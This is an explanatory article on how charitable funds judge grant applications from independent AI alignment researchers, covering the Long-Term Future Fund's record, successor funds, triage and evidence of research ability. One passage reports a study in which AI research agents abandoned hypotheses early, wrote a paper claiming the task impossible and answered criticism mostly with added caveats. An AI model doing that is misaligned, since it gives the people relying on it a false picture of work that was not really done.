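# Assessing grant applications from independent alignment researchers

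## Independent alignment researchers and the funds that pay them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Most people who do it work for AI companies, universities, government institutes, or nonprofit laboratories. An independent researcher is funded by a personal grant, has no employer or university supervising them, and usually has to find the next grant before the current one runs out.

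Charitable funds pay independent alignment researchers through grants, and fund managers evaluate the applications and vote or decide on them. The grants are small by the standards of research funding, often a few tens of thousands of dollars. The decision is still hard because the fund manager has to judge the person as much as the project, with little evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made such grants from 2017 until it announced its closure in August 2026, left the fullest public record of how fund managers make these decisions.

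### What applicants ask for

Most requests are for one of four kinds of funding. A research stipend pays living costs, and perhaps computing bills, while someone pursues a particular project. An upskilling grant supports someone while they learn the skills of alignment research. For example, a software engineer might spend six months reproducing published experiments, and the fund would judge the grant by what she can do afterwards rather than by her findings. Career transition funding overlaps with upskilling but covers the months between leaving an old profession and getting a first job in alignment research. Bridge funding covers a gap between posts, such as when a fellowship ends in June and a job starts in October.

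How a fund manager judges an application depends on which of these kinds she thinks it is. A stipend should produce research that other people can use. A bridge grant succeeds if the researcher is still in the field when the new post begins, even if they produced nothing in between. Real applications mix the kinds, typically proposing a few months of study followed by a project, so they are easy to misjudge. If she reads such an application as a research proposal, she will find it thin, but if she reads it as a request for training, she may excuse the lack of any research plan.

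### What the evaluator has to do without

When a university laboratory applies for a grant, other people have already done much of the funder's assessment. A hiring committee compared the researcher with other candidates, and a supervisor approved the project and will notice if it stalls. Colleagues see the unfinished work, and journals send the results to reviewers. Independent researchers often have none of these checks. Their record may be a few forum posts and a code repository, none of which anyone had a duty to check. The fund manager therefore has to assess the researcher in a fraction of the time a hiring committee would take, and nobody supervises the work after the grant is paid.

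This lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean the research is worse. Some people work alone because no laboratory wants their idea, and the laboratories are sometimes wrong. But it leaves the fund relying on the applicant's own account, which the applicant has every reason to make flattering. Lightcone Commons, a platform that has matched donors with projects since July 2026, says that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, that even fewer are hard to game, and that applicants' incentive to pitch aggressively often makes evaluation adversarial. Lightcone Commons sells a remedy for these problems, so it has some reason to exaggerate them, but its description fits individual applicants better than almost anyone else.

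By contrast, the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is built around institutions. In its first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 for full applications, and announced 60 grantees. The project had £27 million available by February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that grantees also get computing resources and continuing mentorship from the institute's scientists. Researchers who mostly have colleagues and supervisors already therefore get more of both, while those working alone typically get only money.

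### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Its "longtermist" remit allowed it to support anything likely to improve humanity's distant future, though in its last years it gave mostly to work on AI risk. It relied on part-time fund managers who spent most of their working hours on research, policy or running organisations.

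Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, gave his reasons for closing it in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026), speaking for himself and not for every fund manager. One reason was that by 2026 several other funders ran high-volume programmes for technical research and career transitions, whereas in 2017 few others had made grants in AI safety. He also doubted that evaluators' limited time was the main obstacle to donors spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field lacked the ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to acquire it because it kept people away from technical work and from building organisations. He and his colleagues also had other projects that they felt would have more impact.

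Parikh's remaining reason was that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward for CEA, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk. Over the years, he found himself narrowing the grants he would consider to those CEA could handle. He called this trade-off reasonable for CEA but didn't want to make it himself, and he noted that CEA was working on smoother procedures.

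That should probably worry applicants more than the closure itself. The legal checks for a $20,000 stipend can take a charity nearly as much work as those for a grant many times larger. This may be one of the unspecified "good reasons" EA Funds says many institutional funders have for not making first grants of around $25,000.

Parikh also said the name would not pass to a new team because he thinks the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. If he is right, the results of those 820 grants are decent evidence about him and his colleagues, but weak evidence about any successor that receives the same applications. The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to EA Funds' new fund as a seed grant.

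### Who takes these applications now

That new fund is the Transformative AI Fund, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head and Parikh as an adviser. Individuals can apply at any time and need no introduction. EA Funds says the fund has about $1 million in seed money. It expects grants to be typically below $150,000, rarely above $300,000, and never above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. At the launch, it declined to promise response times, but it promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked to be judged by its quarterly reports.

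The Transformative AI Fund differs somewhat from its predecessor. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but that organisations able to hire are scarce. An independent researcher who wants to spend a year on one problem is eligible, but the fund's founding argument focuses on people who might start an organisation if they received their first funding early enough.

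Lightcone Commons, by contrast, is a marketplace with many donors. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, launched it. He also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. He planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and to hold a round every three months. Recruited evaluators rank the projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. The form in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistics. When an individual applies, staff decide whether the work counts as charitable. If it does, they provide fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the donation and is responsible for its use. Some donors can also fund work that doesn't count as charitable. Applicants in Russia and India will probably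 get nothing, because Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send grants there.

The platform's slow decisions are a problem for applicants without a salary. Under the launch timetable in Lightcone Commons, anyone who missed the deadline of 23 August 2026 would wait until about 23 January 2027 for an answer. Habryka told a critic that later rounds should average closer to two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds. He also built in a faster route. A donor gives a trusted person a budget for immediate grants, and the next round repays the budget if it funds the same project. By mid-November the platform had decided its first round and was still taking applications.

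The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, has been open since December 2023, with Parikh as managing director. It funds technical research, policy and training programmes for new researchers, according to its donor profile, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to continue there part-time. The ARM Fund's public grant record is thinner. In March 2026 its *Grants* page listed detailed announcements as still in preparation, and the examples on it were grants the team had recommended at the Long-Term Future Fund, including $200,000 for computing at a University of Cambridge research group.

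In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities in AI safety, held a $1 million round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and anyone could read and comment on most of each application. The Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, also funds individuals. Through its *Secure AI Grant*, it gives away $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, and it aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline.

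The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its Project Tailwind, which Astral Codex Ten announced in September 2026, offers founders of new AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build at scale. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That grant is larger than everything the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Moskovitz's money can also reach individuals through Lightcone Commons, since he tentatively put about $5 million into its first round.

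### Hits-based giving and the counterfactual

Most funds that pay individuals expect most of their grants to achieve little. This approach is called hits-based giving. A funder accepts many failures because a few successes can be valuable enough to make up for them. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $40,000, and 99 achieve little, but the last recipient has an idea that a dozen laboratories take up. If that idea is worth more than $4 million to the field, it is worth more than all the grants cost. EA Funds reasons this way about the Transformative AI Fund, expecting no return or a modest one from most grants and relying on "the occasional home run".

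On this view a failed grant doesn't show that the decision was bad, and a fund manager's worst mistake may be a rejection that nobody ever hears about. That makes a fund very hard to hold to account, because for years a fund with bad judgement looks just like one with good judgement that hasn't been lucky yet. The problem is worst for small funds. A $1 million fund making $25,000 grants can make only forty of them, and if one grant in a hundred is a hit, it has about a two in three chance of finding none.

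The argument also wrongly assumes that failures never do harm. The ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* describes one such harm, "safety-washing", in which research makes a dangerous system look safer than it is and so encourages complacency. A fund manager who considers only how good a project could be will miss this risk.

An evaluator also needs to consider the counterfactual, which is what the applicant would have done, and who would have paid, without this grant. A grant gets credit only for the difference it makes. EA Funds describes the typical case, in which applicants who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure but possibly less impactful job. If a researcher's funded year would be worth 10 units, on whatever scale the fund uses, and her first year of a PhD would be worth 6, the grant adds 4. If she would otherwise have left for an unrelated job worth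 nothing to alignment, the same grant for the same work adds all 10. This reasoning can favour a weaker candidate with no alternative over a stronger one with three offers, which feels unfair to applicants.

It is harder to judge who else would have paid. If another fund would certainly have covered the whole stipend, paying it changes nothing for the researcher. It frees the other fund's money, so the grant is worth whatever that fund does with it next. Every funder can see this and is tempted to wait. Lightcone Commons describes the result as a contest to be last, in which whoever holds back keeps more money for the things only they care about. For an applicant living on savings, the delay while two willing funders wait for each other can be as bad as a refusal. Lightcone Commons proposes that donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving.

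### Four decisions

What the fund manager finally has to settle is whether to fund, how much to give, for how long, and on what conditions.

A fund decides whether to approve an application by comparing its expected value per dollar with the funding bar, the lowest value the fund will accept. The bar changes with the money available and the competing applications, so the same application can be rejected in one season and funded in the next. The size of the grant depends partly on rent, taxes and computing bills. A fund can also grant part of the amount requested. Lightcone Commons allows for this through the S-process, in which evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each project and an algorithm allocates donors' money accordingly.

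A stipend's cost is mostly a monthly sum times the number of months, so the length of the grant largely determines its amount. The length also determines when the fund next reviews the work, which is why some first grants are short trials, made partly to learn whether the person does good work.

Conditions are the closest a fund comes to supervising a grantee. The Foresight Institute may pay longer or more expensive projects in instalments, and grantmaking.ai asks its grantees for brief public updates every quarter. Each condition takes some of the researcher's time and the fund's attention, and a fund manager with hundreds of small grants can't read every update closely. The four choices can also be adjusted to offset one another. A fund manager who would refuse a full year at $80,000 may reasonably agree to three months at $20,000, with a written account of the results required before any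 discussion of further funding.

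## The first reading: sorting applications quickly

Before a fund manager settles a grant's amount and conditions, she has to decide whether the application deserves more than a quick look. She often makes that decision alone, from a form that took the applicant an hour or two to write.

### The form and its first reader

Funds deliberately keep their forms short. Tom Barnes, a manager at EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund, quotes its advice to spend one to two hours writing an application, not counting time spent planning the project. Lightcone Commons lets applicants structure three of its four required sections however they like and revise the text after submitting it. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can read the application, and any of them may show it to outsiders for comment. Applicants should therefore leave out highly sensitive material and ask evaluators to get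 in touch.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the chair assigned the applications. Asya Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, says that by default one fund manager evaluated an application and she, as chair, checked the result. In a public question session, Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one fund manager described the same default, while another said two or three people usually evaluated an application. More people looked at large applications and at those close to the funding bar.

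One manager guessed that the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff, or roughly 2,900 working hours a year. Bergal counted 878 applications in the year to March 2023. That works out to a little over three hours per application, including any calls, votes and correspondence. An application that failed at the first reading probably took far less.

Some applications fail because they have nothing to do with the fund's purpose. A reviewer can reject a homeless shelter's application to an AI risk fund in under a minute. Others fail for administrative reasons. One manager recalled that the charity handling the fund's payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000, because the paperwork cost too much. The charity's legal status may also have ruled out work on legislation.

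Research proposals can fail quickly too. A fund manager in the same session worried about applicants who didn't know the earlier work in a well-studied area, and about those who knew it but couldn't explain what their project would add. His example was adversarial robustness, the study of making models resist inputs designed to cause errors, which researchers inside and outside AI safety have worked on for years. He didn't insist on novelty, and an applicant could argue that an area deserves ten years of work and has had only two, as long as she said so openly.

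### How many applications succeed

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) in the eleven months to March 2024, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). It desk-rejected 153 applications, a little under a fifth, meaning that it refused them without a full evaluation. It accepted 23.7% of the remaining 672.

The fund had accepted a much larger share of applications shortly before. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections. These figures imply that the fund desk-rejected about a quarter of applications, so the later fall in acceptances came from fund managers refusing applications they had properly evaluated, rather than from stricter sorting at the start.

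The main reason was probably money. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when less funding was available for the whole field, and raised it several more times as its own cash ran short. The bar peaked around September 2023. An acceptance rate is a poor guide to an applicant's chances because it depends on how much money the fund had and how many irrelevant applications arrived that year.

### Waiting for an answer

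Until 2021 the fund took applications in three rounds a year. Anyone who missed a deadline could expect an answer about five months later, according to EA Funds, although the fund could make exceptions. In June 2021 it began accepting applications at any time, and EA Funds aimed to evaluate most within 21 days and all within 42. One commenter welcomed the change because he knew people who had moved on to work they considered less valuable when no round was open. Bergal, who pushed for the change, thinks it substantially increased the fund's impact by bringing in opportunities that other funders missed.

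The fund missed its target. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, and the mean over its whole history was 54 days when Bergal wrote. Because the mean was so far above the median, some applicants must have waited many months. Under the 2021 arrangements, successful applicants then typically waited another three and a half weeks for the money. The fund later relaxed its promise to a response within eight weeks, and typically within four, but EA Funds still advertised grants "usually granted within 21 days" on a page that also announced the search for a full-time chair.

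In the 2023 question session, a critic complained that the fund missed even the eight-week limit and that applicants had to send several emails to find out what was happening. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising replied that two months was probably faster than 80% of institutional funders. Both may be right, but a charity waiting for a foundation can usually keep paying its staff, while an independent researcher may have no income. A researcher who knows she will wait three months can look for temporary work, which she may not do if the fund has told her to expect three weeks. Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations, but he doubted that doing so would have increased its impact by more than 10%. That estimate may well be fair, but most of the harm from inaccurate expectations fell on applicants.

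In February 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund went back to funding rounds as a trial. Applicants who met the 15 February deadline would hear back by 31 March, and the fund expected to pay most grants by 30 April. The fund wanted to reset its bar for a changed funding environment, show donors more clearly what their money achieved, and give applicants predictable dates. Rounds also suit part-time evaluators, who can plan for one busy period instead of tracking hundreds of separate deadlines. Urgent applications could use a fast track but had to meet a substantially higher bar.

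The dates were predictable only for people who applied in time. In a reminder just before the deadline, the Long-Term Future Fund (2025) could only say the next round would probably be in the following quarter. The Transformative AI Fund avoids this problem by having no rounds, but EA Funds warned that answers would take longer in the fund's first few months.

### Good applicants rejected, weak applicants funded

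A fund manager who reads quickly may fund someone who produces nothing useful, or reject someone who would have done excellent work. Hits-based funders worry more about the second mistake.

Quick readers are especially likely to reject good applicants whose work is at an early stage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two proposals for studying news systems that use AI. One concerns a language with few speakers and no dataset, while the other concerns English and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the smaller language stays poorly studied because nobody studied it before. An alignment researcher with an unfashionable idea and no results yet is in much the same position.

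More reading time would reduce both mistakes, but not much of it is justified for a small grant. Suppose five extra hours on a $30,000 application have a one in ten chance of reversing the decision, and a reversal is worth $15,000 on average. The five hours are then worth $1,500, or $300 each. If the application is for $1 million and the value of a reversal rises in proportion, each hour is worth $10,000, so a fund manager with extra time should spend it on the larger application.

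The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have worked roughly this way. One of its managers guessed that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, while a team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made 350 to 450 with seven or eight staff. By that estimate, the fund made about three times as many grants per person, though Open Philanthropy's were much larger. The calculation assumes that even the best outcome of a small grant is small, which hits-based funders don't believe. If anything in a $30,000 application suggests an exceptional idea, the extra hours may be worth far more than $300.

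Joel Becker, replying to Bergal's post, suggested another way to save senior evaluators' time. A junior evaluator, trained mainly to notice possible harms, would rate how much damage each project could do. She could approve low-risk projects on her own, and a senior colleague would check the risky ones. The fund would end up making some weak but harmless grants. This wouldn't help good applicants whom the junior evaluator rejects, but Becker noted that a fund more worried about missing great grants could adapt the checks.

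### Rejection without feedback

The Long-Term Future Fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants, as one of its managers admitted in Zhang's question session, and even successful applicants got little. Lack of time is the obvious explanation. In the eleven months to March 2024 there were 666 applications that the fund didn't accept. Half an hour of feedback on each would have taken 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. The fund already had trouble answering people at all.

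Some reasons for rejection are also hard to share. Zhang and colleagues mention that the fund declined some projects that looked good at first, often because of surprising private information. A fund manager who explains such a decision risks exposing her source. Detailed feedback may also start an argument, or teach an applicant to improve only the wording of a bad plan.

Without feedback, applicants can't tell whether they came close, which matters a lot when the bar changes. By spring 2024 the fund's bar had fallen back to about its early 2023 level, and Zhang and colleagues expected projects just below the old bar to be just above the new one. Someone rejected without feedback in September 2023 could have abandoned a project that the same fund would have supported six months later. In the question session, a fund manager told rejected applicants that the decisions were very noisy and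 that they should consider continuing in their own time or with other funding. This advice was honest, but it was the same for everyone. A fund could add one line to each rejection saying whether it would welcome another application. This would take seconds and tell applicants most of what they need to know.

### Part-time practitioners or full-time staff

Parikh preferred part-time evaluators partly because full-time grantmaking keeps people away from the work they fund. When he announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, he added that few full-time grantmakers understand any area deeply without many years of earlier experience, so they find it hard to back promising, low-status ideas. He also thought their past commitments made it harder for them to change direction quickly.

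Bergal describes the problems with relying on part-time evaluators. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund and had no supervisor holding them to deadlines. They often left to concentrate on their main jobs. As applications increased, Bergal became the bottleneck, and the fund's culture changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In late 2022, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had supported similar work, collapsed. More people then applied, there was less money for them, and each decision became harder.

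Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, replied that it should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. In her experience, busy evaluators relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so they were likely to miss promising strangers. Bergal was less sure, because she had found that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought were really good, or overlooked a serious drawback. She often couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

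EA Funds chose a full-time team for the Transformative AI Fund. It argues that dedicated staff can answer applicants quickly and reliably, and that people who see thousands of applications gain a better overview of the field. Its main example is its own Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it attributes primarily to a full-time head and the team she hired. That fund has raised significant amounts of money, but its success is weak evidence of how well full-time staff judge alignment research. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the old fund in 2023 and chose to rely on it, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* doesn't extend that conclusion to the new team.

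For the first reading, the case for full-time staff seems stronger. Someone has to open every application within days, and people who do this after their main job often won't. Parikh concedes that small grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism benefit greatly from dedicated capacity. But a generalist may take only five minutes to reject an unusual technical proposal that a specialist would have taken seriously. A full-time team could reduce that risk by sending any technical proposal it doesn't understand to a working researcher before rejecting it.

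### Applications written and screened by language models

Language models have made applications much easier to write, but somebody still has to read them. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary science funding. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its Starting Grants in 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase must come from wider eligibility, since researchers can now apply zero to ten years after their doctorate, instead of two to seven.

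Mari Moora, a former member of one of the council's evaluation panels, also blames AI. She says that average quality hasn't risen and that she had to review many more applications that may have been written mostly by a model. She recognised them because they were dull and lacked original ideas. She couldn't have spotted good applications written with a model's help that way, so her impression may be too harsh on AI-assisted writing in general.

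Journals have better data, although a paper isn't a grant application. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared. The editors used a detection tool to estimate how much of each text came from AI. Papers with higher estimates were harder to read, and reviewers rejected them more often.

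Alignment funds are probably quite exposed to this problem, because a model can fill in a short, free-form application in minutes. A clear summary of a research area is now much weaker evidence that the applicant understands it than it used to be. Fund managers therefore have to rely more on earlier work and conversation. UKRI, the British government's main research funding body, plans to use interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards.

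Funders can also use AI models to read applications. CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, used AI to reject half the applications before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to reassess all the rejected applications after a backlash.

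Yusuf (2026) tested how closely such scores match those of experts in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. He had six open-weight models (which anyone can download) score 2,267 recent British grant applications. The best model's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two human reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between panel members.

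Yusuf suggests that models might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, but a correlation of 0.26 is too low for a cut as deep as CRANE's. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a model that discarded the lower half would reject about three in ten of the applications that reviewers placed in their top tenth. Stronger models may match the experts' scores more closely, but those scores are themselves a poor test for an alignment fund, which is looking for unusual applicants whom most reviewers would miss.

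UKRI is being more careful. It will test desk rejection by its own staff, and it will run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made. An alignment fund with several years of records could run the same comparison and count how many of its best grantees the AI would have rejected.

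## Judging the applicant and the research plan

An application that passes the first reading may get a few hours of a fund manager's attention. She has to decide whether the applicant can do research and whether this plan is worth trying. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund used to publish their reasons under their own names. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants, and *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers another 18. Both reports deal only with successful applications, and grantees saw the text before publication. The reports are good evidence of why fund managers approved grants, but they don't show how many rejected applicants had the same strengths.

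### Earlier research and code

Finished research is the most direct evidence that someone can do more of it. A good paper shows that its author chose a question small enough to answer, kept going when the first approach failed, and could explain the result to strangers. A list of papers shows much less, because a coauthor may have had the idea or a supervisor may have chosen the method. The fund manager can check what the applicant contributed by reading one piece closely and asking about something it leaves out, such as why the applicant didn't run an obvious experiment, since people who did the work usually remember the reason.

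Adam Shimi had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing when he asked for $60,000 to spend a year on alignment. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, noticed that Shimi's earlier work had only six citations, although it had appeared at reasonable conferences. Gleave didn't know that field well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on what Shimi had since written about AI. He particularly liked a literature review of goal-directedness, the question of when it makes sense to describe a system as pursuing goals. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. Shimi cleared it partly because he already had research experience and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was mentoring him for about an hour a week.

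Gleave seems right to have given more weight to a text he could evaluate than to a publication list he couldn't, but this approach fails when an applicant has written little down. Joe Collman worked on AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. According to Bergal and colleagues, Gleave found one of Collman's new ideas promising but couldn't assess it fully because there was no detailed write-up. After interviewing Collman, Gleave supported a $35,000 grant. A fund manager who read only documents might have rejected Collman, but accepting a good interview in place of documents will sometimes lead to funding people who merely speak well.

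Code shows that an applicant can build and run an experiment. The fund manager can test this in a short call by asking the applicant to explain one result and predict how it would change under a different setting. An empty public profile is weak evidence against an applicant, since an engineer's best code usually belongs to an employer. Good code is also weak evidence that someone can choose a research problem. Hubinger counted James Bernardi's engineering background in favour of a $28,320 grant, but Bernardi was joining a project that Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had already defined.

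### Papers and code produced with AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits for the model, further credits for computing, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

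The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but discarded them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables gave up six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent its remaining 110 hours or so on a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

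Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, so a fund shouldn't treat the result as permanent.

For now, a complete paper with working code is weak evidence that the applicant can carry out a research project. Each of the two main runs spent less than half of its $3,000, so anyone can have a poor paper of this kind within a week for under $1,500 plus computing costs. The agents lacked judgement, so the fund manager should look for it in the applicant. She can ask which approaches the applicant abandoned, on what evidence, and whether they ever went back to one. Surface signs, such as the number of references,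 will be less useful. The agent's paper on personas cited 16 works and the researchers' own cited 52, but an applicant can fix that with one more instruction to the agent. Using agents isn't a fault in itself, because someone who directs them well may get more done than a better programmer who works without them.

Acceptance by a conference doesn't settle whether an applicant's work is good. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Since papers take little effort to generate, an applicant could also submit ten and list only the one that got in. A fund manager can reasonably ask what else the applicant submitted.

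### Public writing

Many independent researchers have no papers but have years of public posts, which can show how they think while they are still working out an answer. Oliver Habryka first recommended a grant to Alexander Turner in 2019. Turner had been reviewing mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asking readers what to study next, and publishing his hypotheses early enough for people to correct them. Habryka wanted many others to learn this way. He thought Turner's research topic, impact measures, which are ways of discouraging an AI system from causing large side effects, was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He wrote that the grant endorsed Turner's process, not his research direction, and that he probably wouldn't have recommended it without support from other researchers he trusted. By 2020 Turner's results had made Habryka more open to the approach, and in 2021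 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 to continue the work.

Habryka relied on public writing even more heavily with David Manheim. He wasn't excited by the project Manheim proposed in 2019, but he trusted Manheim's judgement, partly because Manheim argued his views publicly. Habryka said he likely wouldn't have recommended the grant without that record.

Posts are easier to check than most evidence because readers' objections often appear below them. The fund manager can look for a strong criticism and see whether the author answered it, changed the claim or didn't respond. A posting history that goes back several years is also hard to fake, even with a language model. But relying on posts favours people who write easily in English, enjoy arguing in public and use the forums that fund managers read. A fund could invite applicants who dislike forums to send private research notes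 instead.

### Mentored programmes

A place on a mentored programme shows that somebody has already compared the applicant with others. The work done there is harder to judge, because the mentor often supplies the question and rescues the project when it stalls. An applicant who did well with weekly supervision may do badly without it. The fund manager should ask which decisions were the applicant's own, and the mentor may be able to confirm the answer.

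Output alone can mislead here too. When Habryka looked at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out alignment research in teams, he took it as a very positive sign that everyone at its second camp had produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository. But he found no comments on any of it from alignment researchers, so he couldn't tell whether the participants had received the feedback that newcomers need. Many had put their work in formats that take a long time to read.

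Even good mentoring doesn't guarantee a research career. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. That figure leaves out anyone who went to a university or a nonprofit, so it understates how many stayed in the field.

Programmes also miss people who can't move abroad or leave a job for three months. Work done for a programme application may still be useful to a fund. In the comments on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a mentor for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, says that many applicants who are completely new to the subject spend a weekend on a small project. He expects this to teach them more than a lot of reading would about whether they want to do this work. A fund manager could ask to see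 the project even if the programme turned the applicant down.

### Credentials and success in other fields

Degrees are easy to verify and hard to fake, but they mostly show how someone did in an earlier competition. Daniel Eth, a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, was usually sceptical of relying on them. He made an exception for a group doing legal research, because he expected policymakers and legal scholars to take its ideas more seriously if the authors had prestigious degrees.

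The value of a credential can depend on a single employer. Aryeh Englander received $100,000 to work half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory while taking a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal" because the university had little name recognition outside the laboratory. But Englander planned to stay at the laboratory, and he couldn't lead an AI safety project there without a doctorate. For an independent researcher, who has no such employer to satisfy, a doctorate matters mainly as practice in finishing long projects, as Gleave treated it in Shimi's case. Nanda thinks people should treat a PhD as a place to gain skills and leave when something better appears, so an unfinished one needn't count against an applicant.

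Success in another field shows that someone can become good at something difficult. Habryka noted that Manheim was a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predictions, and thought this indicated good judgement in general. It probably does, but forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and chess players and traders usually find out much sooner. Alignment researchers can work for a year without learning whether their idea was any good. Experience of choosing problems with no known answer is therefore more relevant than a medal for solving problems someone else set. Applicants may exaggerate their part in a team's success, so the fund manager should ask exactly what they did.

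### Applicants with no record in AI safety

In *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund says it favours people who have done valuable work before, especially in an area close to the proposal. It is also "very open" to applicants with no experience in AI safety if other signals suggest they may do great work. The fund doesn't list those signals, so its managers are free to recognise unusual people, but applicants have to guess what counts. It also values grants that teach funders something, so it may support a person or an approach partly to find out whether it works. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy also invited researchers who had barely thought about the call's topics, because it had seen many people switch fields and do useful work.

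When Marc-Everin Carauleanu asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans, nobody at the fund knew much about him, and he seemed to have no record in AI safety. Hubinger recommended the grant mainly because he thought the project showed research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth the effort. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and Hubinger thought the origins of altruism could help explain how to make AI systems care about others. He also spoke to Carauleanu and knew the person Carauleanu would be working with, and the small size of the grant helped slightly.

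A fund manager can reasonably look for taste in a stranger, but it's hard to separate from agreement. If she already finds a question exciting, she will tend to credit the applicant with good taste for asking it. She can guard against this by giving the plan to a colleague with different views. Turner's case is reassuring because Habryka supported a line of research that he himself doubted.

### Assessing the plan

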